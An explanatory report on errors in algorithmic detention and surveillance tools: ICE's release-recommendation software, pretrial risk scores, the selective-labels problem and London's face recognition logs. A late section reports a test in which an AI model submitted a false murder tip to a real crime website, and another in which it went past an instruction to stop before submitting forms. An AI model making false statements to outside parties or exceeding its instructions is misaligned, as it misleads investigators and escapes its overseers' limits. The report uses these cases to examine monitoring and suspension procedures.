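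The declaration's figures suggest that much of the rise in detention came before the change in the software's recommendations, although the declaration attributes the rise to that change. The software recommended release for 148 low-risk people in 2017, all of them before the June update. Over the full year, the office released only 33 low-risk people and set a bond for three, so officers or supervisors must have rejected at least 112 of the 148 recommendations. Koulish and Evans likewise found that New York officers began dissenting from the algorithm in February 2017, soon after Trump took office, and they argue that the June update formalised what was already happening.

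Detention without bond at the New York office rose even more in 2015, from 60% of people across all risk levels in 2014 to 92%. "Bond" disappeared from the software that year, but the government had also changed its enforcement priorities in November 2014, and the number of low-risk people in the records fell from 331 to 124. The office was dealing with a different group of people, so comparing the two years can't isolate the effect of the software.

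In 2020, two detainees, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, sued on behalf of people detained by the New York office. They alleged that it had a secret policy of refusing release to almost everyone, when the law required it to consider each person individually. The government's main defence was that no such policy existed. On 31 March, Judge Alvin Hellerstein announced his ruling in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, granting a preliminary injunction, which is a provisional order that does not finally decide the facts.

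An initial decision to detain someone can also stand for weeks. According to the complaint, ICE arrested Velesaca on 30 January, and he first appeared before an immigration judge 25 days later. The judge refused him bond on 4 March, so his detention may not have been needless. But the complaint says that immigration judges grant bond to about 40% of people who get a full bond hearing. If that is right, many people whom officers had refused to release spent weeks in jail before a judge let them out.

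### Why judges and immigration officers responded differently

Judges often reject a tool's advice, but seeing the PSA still raised the release rate in Utah by about 5 percentage points. ICE's update lowered its release rate by about the same amount, which halved releases because so few people were getting out of immigration detention to begin with.

The clearer difference is in which recommendations officials rejected.

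| | Rejected recommendations to release | Rejected recommendations not to release |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin judge | 11% | 48% |
| Utah judges | 72% | 16% |
| Immigration officers before June 2017 | well over half | almost none |

The Wisconsin and Utah judges used the same scoring formula, so its accuracy is unlikely to explain why they overrode it in opposite directions. Judges in both states mostly overrode the tool in favour of what they would have done without it. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

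Fear of blame may explain part of this. Like the AI companies deciding whom to report, an officer has more to fear from a miss than from a false alarm. A recommendation to release gives the officer some protection, because they can say that the software recommended it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright tested the effect of recommendations in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when judges kept receiving the same predictions but the recommendations attached to them changed. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. The results are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it.

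Hierarchy probably matters even more. Judges are independent, and nobody can overrule a bail decision merely because it departs from a score, but an immigration officer answers to a supervisor who can reverse the decision the same day. When the agency removed "release" from the screen, officers could reasonably have taken the change as an instruction, especially once supervisors began overruling more of their releases. The PSA trials changed only what judges knew about a defendant, whereas officers also learned from the immigration update what their employer wanted.

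Workload and mood affect officers too. Koulish and Calvo report that, under a single version of the immigration software, officers objected to low-risk ratings more often on Thursdays and less often on Fridays. The objection rate also varied with the mix of cases at each office, and it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached. A person's risk is unlikely to depend on the day of the week, so some of these objections had little to do with the person in custody. Koulish and Calvo link the pre-election rise to politics because the officers' union had endorsed Trump, but they can't rule out every other cause.

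The effort of overriding a recommendation is a weaker explanation. After June 2017, an officer who wanted to release someone against a recommendation to detain had to write down reasons and persuade a supervisor, which must have discouraged some releases. But before the update, ICE officers had to explain in writing every rejection of a recommendation to release, and they still rejected most of those recommendations. An agency that tried to reduce needless detentions by making officers justify each detention of a low-risk person in writing would be using roughly the same rule.

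## Monitoring: finding errors that detention hides

An agency that makes its officers justify every detention in writing will still not learn how many of the people it held would have harmed nobody. Police records show a miss, when a court releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but no record shows a false alarm, when it detains someone who would have committed no crime. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that the people who make the decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

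### How retraining can hide the errors

Suppose a county assesses 1,000 defendants a year and detains everyone its tool flags. In the first year, the tool flags 200 people, of whom 20 would have committed a violent offence if released. Of the 800 people released, 16 commit one. The developer counts a case as an error only if the records show the tool was wrong, so it counts only those 16 cases.

The developer then retrains the tool to catch more of the offenders it missed. Of the 800 people released, 16 offended, and six of those 16 were among the 100 who had another charge pending. The new version therefore also flags people with pending charges. If the next year's defendants are similar, the results are as follows:

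| | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 200 | 300 |
| Detained, would have been violent | 20 | 26 |
| Detained, would have been harmless | 180 | 274 |
| Released, then violent | 16 | 10 |
| Accuracy according to the records | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| True accuracy | 80.4% | 71.6% |

The county now jails 94 more harmless people to prevent six more offences. Some people might accept that exchange, but nobody in the county knows they have made it, because the records show only an improvement and would show a perfect result if the tool flagged everyone.

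If detained people were left out of the data, the tool would learn nothing about defendants like them. Recording them as people who did not offend would teach the tool that the defendants who worry judges most are the safest.

### What detention does to different people

A perfect record of what everyone would do if released would still leave out what would happen to them if detained. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups by how each would behave under each of two decisions.

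| Group | Re-arrested if released without cash bail? | Re-arrested if required to post bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Someone in the backlash group might lose his job while in jail and start stealing after he gets out. Someone in the "hopeless" group offends whatever the judge decides, perhaps after paying bail. The Utah trial followed people for two years, long enough for either to happen.

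A risk score estimates only the chance of re-arrest without bail, so it rates both the preventable and hopeless groups as risky, and both the safe and backlash groups as not risky. Suppose two counties each have 100 people with a 30% score.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 68 | 60 |
| Preventable | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | 2 | 10 |
| Hopeless | 5 | 25 |
| Re-arrested if all are released without bail | 30 | 30 |
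| Re-arrested if all must post bail | 7 | 35 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both counties. But requiring bail from all 100 people reduces the number re-arrested by 23 in County A and increases it by five in County B.

Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because a judge cannot both require bail and release him without it. Even an experiment that imposed bail at random would not fully reveal the size of each group. In County A, it would show re-arrest rates of 30% without bail and 7% with it, which would fit either 23 preventable cases and no backlash or 30 preventable cases and seven of backlash.

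Imai and colleagues avoid the difficulty by valuing decisions with a formula that adds a separate term for each outcome, so they need only the two rates. They call the result a triage score, but they have not built one for any court to use. Their method also assumes that researchers know everything that influenced the judge. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from files the researchers obtained, but much less so where a judge meets the defendant.

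### The releases after *Baxstrom v. Herold*

The most direct way to count hidden false alarms is to release people whom officials consider dangerous and see what they do. Officials rarely choose to do this, but a court ruling once forced New York into something close to it. The state had kept a prisoner, Johnnie Baxstrom, in a secure hospital for mentally ill offenders after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that this violated his right to equal protection, partly because other people facing civil commitment could have a jury review the decision.

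The state then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to ordinary psychiatric hospitals. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years. In that time, about 20% assaulted someone, and about 3% behaved dangerously enough for the state to return them to a secure hospital. Among 121 patients whom the researchers followed after discharge into the community, nine were convicted of a crime within about two and a half years, and only one of those convictions was for violence.

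The study shows that psychiatrists had greatly overestimated the danger these patients posed in ordinary hospitals. The state had to transfer the whole group, so the results, unusually, don't depend on officials picking the safest patients. But many of the patients were middle-aged and had spent years in hospital, and most moved to another hospital rather than being released directly, so the study doesn't provide an error rate for a 20-year-old defendant going home.

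### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts that assign cases to judges by rota create a natural experiment. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom police re-arrest 60. The lenient judge releases 700, of whom police re-arrest 80. The lenient judge's extra 100 releases led to 20 extra re-arrests, so these borderline defendants had a 20% risk of re-arrest. The strict judge jailed about 100 similar defendants, and police would not have re-arrested about 80 of them if they had been released.

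Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), cited by Pollanen, applied this reasoning to bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. For a borderline defendant, release within three days reduced the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer people pleaded guilty. It also raised the chance of missing a court date by about 16 points. Released defendants were re-arrested more often before their cases ended but less often afterwards, and over two years the effects roughly cancelled out. This pattern is consistent with detention preventing some crimes and causing others later.

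The method assumes that judges receive similar cases, that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and that the bail judge affects later outcomes only through the release decision. Its main limit is that it measures only defendants about whom judges disagree. It provides no direct evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail, and a tool's most confident flags are likely to be in that group.

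Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) tried to extend the method to everyone. They plotted each New York City judge's release rate against the re-arrests or missed hearings that followed, then continued the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This extrapolation is reasonable if some real judges already release nearly everyone, but if the most lenient judge releases 70%, the trend beyond that point is a guess.

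### Withholding advice at random

The Wisconsin and Utah trials, which withheld the tool's advice at random, could measure a change in the number of needless bail cases but not the total. If a trial shows 20 fewer cases, the total might have fallen from 100 to 80 or from 300 to 280.

The design also requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw the advice, because knowing might change their behavior. In Utah, the researchers assigned people rather than cases, so that someone arrested again stayed in the same group. The state's software could not score people whose out-of-state records it could not read, so the trial left out an unknown number of people.

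An agency could make such a trial permanent by withholding the advice in one case in 20. A judge would still decide every case, so this would raise few ethical problems. But with 10,000 defendants a year, the difference in release rates would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a small agency would have to pool several years of data.

### Whether a court could release people at random

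Releasing some flagged defendants by lottery would measure false alarms directly, which retraining cannot do. In the invented county, judges could release 20 of the 200 flagged defendants at random and would expect about 18 of them to be harmless.

The people who might be hurt by the other two have not agreed to take part in an experiment. The law is also an obstacle, because a judge who has found clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would protect the public cannot then decide at random whether to release the defendant.

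Both objections are weaker for borderline cases. In the earlier example, a needless detention did harm equal to 10 days of jail and a miss did harm equal to 30, which put the threshold at 25%. For someone with a 27% risk, the expected harm is 7.3 days if detained and 8.1 if released, so releasing them by lot adds less than one day. For someone with a 60% risk, the figures are 4 and 18 days. A court could therefore limit the lottery to people just above the threshold for whom a judge has found that either decision would be lawful. It could also supervise those it releases. After 400 such releases, the court would know their true risk to within about four percentage points.

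The Manhattan Bail Project, which began in 1961, is a precedent for leaving part of someone's chance of freedom to a lottery. The Vera Foundation interviewed defendants, identified those it thought a court could safely release, and recommended release to the judge for a random half of them. Judges released about 60% of that half without bail, compared with about 15% of the others. The lottery left people in jail who the researchers believed should be free. A lottery that only adds releases treats defendants better, but it moves the risk to the public.

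Randomly releasing the defendants who look most dangerous is not justifiable, so the false alarm rate for this group will remain uncertain. A tool's developer should say so instead of reporting an accuracy figure that assumes every one of those detentions was right.

### Live face recognition in London

Face recognition errors are easier to find because an officer can check who a flagged person is. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment in London from 6 January to 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts.

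| Denominator | False alerts | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 0.0004% | How often a passing face triggers a false alert |
| Alerts | 0.6% | How often an alert is wrong |

The force calculates its published "false alert rate" by dividing wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned. On 9 January in Croydon, one of nine alerts (11%) was wrong, but the logged rate was 0.01%. London's results are good by either measure, and its share of wrong alerts is about a fifth of Western Australia's.

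The log also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and none as false but unconfirmed. If all of those alerts were false, the share of false alerts would rise to 2.3%. Some rows also contain errors, such as one for Catford that lists 13 alerts but counts 13 as true and one as false.

A correct alert does not always lead to police action. In Tooting on 26 March, all 15 alerts were correct, but officers made two arrests and took no action in 12 cases. The reasons are not in the log, so it is impossible to tell whether those 12 people should have been on the watchlist.

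Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the transport police's trial at London railway stations cost over £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. The only alert was wrong and led to no arrest. A false alert rate measured as a share of faces scanned would not have shown that the system was finding nobody.

Small numbers also make it hard to compare groups. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were Black and false alerts were random, the chance of at least eight of the ten being for Black people would be about 5%. If a quarter were Black, the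 chance would be about 1 in 2,400.

The force may have made a different comparison. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* also cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds police use. But a test with volunteers cannot show who is flagged on a particular street. A force could have someone tally a sample of the passing crowd by ethnicity and gender, which would supply the missing denominator for comparing how often each group is flagged.

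Volunteers are more useful for measuring misses, which don't appear in a log of alerts. Testers add the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, have them walk past the cameras and count how many the software recognises. In the laboratory's 2023 tests, the software recognised about 89% at a threshold of 0.6. The Metropolitan Police normally uses 0.64, which should reduce false alerts and increase misses.

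### What zero errors can prove

An agency may report that it has found no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If errors occur independently at rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is about e^(−*pn*), which falls below 5% when *pn* is more than about 3. Finding no errors in *n* cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. The true rate could still be about 3% after a hundred cases without an error, or 0.3% after a thousand.

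The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in a year, none of them resulting from a false alert. By this rule, up to about 0.3% of such arrests could still result from false alerts in the long run. The risk of arrest for someone the system wrongly flags must be estimated from the people it wrongly flagged, so *n* is only 10. The rule is a rough approximation for such a small number, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%.

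Officers did not stop four of those ten people and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes, which is more reassuring than the figure of zero.

The Home Office trial at Holyhead had no false alerts among about 7,500 faces. This is consistent with a false-alert rate of up to 0.04%, which is within its target of 0.1%. This estimate assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so a thousand correct alerts in daylight are little evidence about a camera at night.

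### What an operator should record

The records that would reveal most of the failures described so far are not hard to collect.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| People assessed, flags and known false alarms, by group | Whether errors fall more heavily on some people |
| Overrides in each direction, with reasons | Whether officials reject advice to release more readily than advice to detain |
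| Cancelled flags that someone acted on | Breakdowns like the one at Kenwood High School |
| Hours held before a person reviewed the case | Failures to decide |
| Reversals, with the date and the new evidence | False alarms that emerged late, and what exposed them |

An operator should publish the longest waits as well as the average. If 99 people wait two hours for review and one waits five days, the average is a little over three hours. The operator should also interpret reversals carefully, because a rise may mean that the system has got worse or that defence lawyers have got better at finding its mistakes.

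European law will require only some of this. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a system for remote biometric identification must log when officials used it, which database they searched, the images that led to a match and who verified the result. The required entries do not include whether the match was right or how long police held the person. The EU has postponed the duty, which now applies from December 2027.

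Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited the Metropolitan Police's face recognition in 2026. It found that the force did not officially record who had completed its training on live systems, and that staff differed in how well they understood the procedure for reporting data breaches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force's controls "reasonable". The police inspectorate suggested that British forces do not collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works in investigations.

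### The false tip in Philadelphia

A false report can also go unnoticed because neither the sender nor the recipient is looking for it. At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police tips about unsolved killings. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the message said the sender recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.

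Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect and that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Based on the transcript, the company thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

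A false tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted to a Philadelphia crime website went into the site's spam and never reached investigators. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it was the time taken to detect the submission. The test's instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not bar it from submitting forms, so an automatic check for breaches would probably have found nothing wrong. The police's spam filter had removed the one thing that might have led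 a detective to ask questions. To find the submission, someone had to go back over what the model had done.

The nine days were a delay in reporting, which a company can shorten by setting a deadline in advance. A day would have been enough to warn the police that a tip was false, even if a full explanation took longer.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That is true of the tip, but mostly because a spam filter caught it, for reasons the police did not explain. A filter that catches a false tip can also catch a genuine witness's message, and if nobody reads the spam folder, no record will show that the message was missed. Reading a random sample of the folder each week would be an easy way to check for such misses.

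Better instructions would help but would not be enough. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it still submitted forms several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would appear. After discovering the tip, Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions whether or not the model follows instructions.

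### When to suspend a system, and who can do it

Before switching a system on, an operator should decide which results will stop it. London, for example, produces roughly 300 alerts a month. If 0.6% of alerts are normally false, as its record suggests, about two in every 300 will be false. Six or more false alerts in 300 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the operator should then stop deployments until someone has found the cause.

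Some single events are serious enough to call for a response without any statistics, such as police acting on a cancelled alert, a person being left in a cell past the deadline because nobody opened the file, or a system producing a result that cannot be true. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged, for example, that face recognition in Rite Aid's pharmacies once produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores, for a single person on its list. Missing records should count as well, since an operator that has stopped logging false alarms cannot know whether it has passed its limit for them.

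What to suspend depends on what would replace it. When police switch off a face recognition camera, officers go back to looking for wanted people themselves. When a court withdraws a risk tool, judges decide without it, and in Utah that would probably mean fewer releases. After an incident like Kenwood's, a school could keep the gun detector running but send its alerts only to the reviewers.

Whoever is running the system at the time can act fastest and should be able to stop it without asking permission. The head of the agency can end its use altogether. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation with reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator.

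Regulators can also order an organization to stop using a system. The British data protection regulator can issue a notice forbidding the use of personal data in a system. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after alleging, among other things, that the company had failed to track false alerts.

Courts can intervene too, but usually only after somebody sues. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. A challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology failed in 2026. A lawsuit takes months or years, and the people with the strongest reason to bring one may not know that a system flagged them.

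Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. The manager who runs it will usually want it running again, so before it restarts, someone outside that manager's chain of command should see the cause of the failure, the correction, and a test showing that the correction works.
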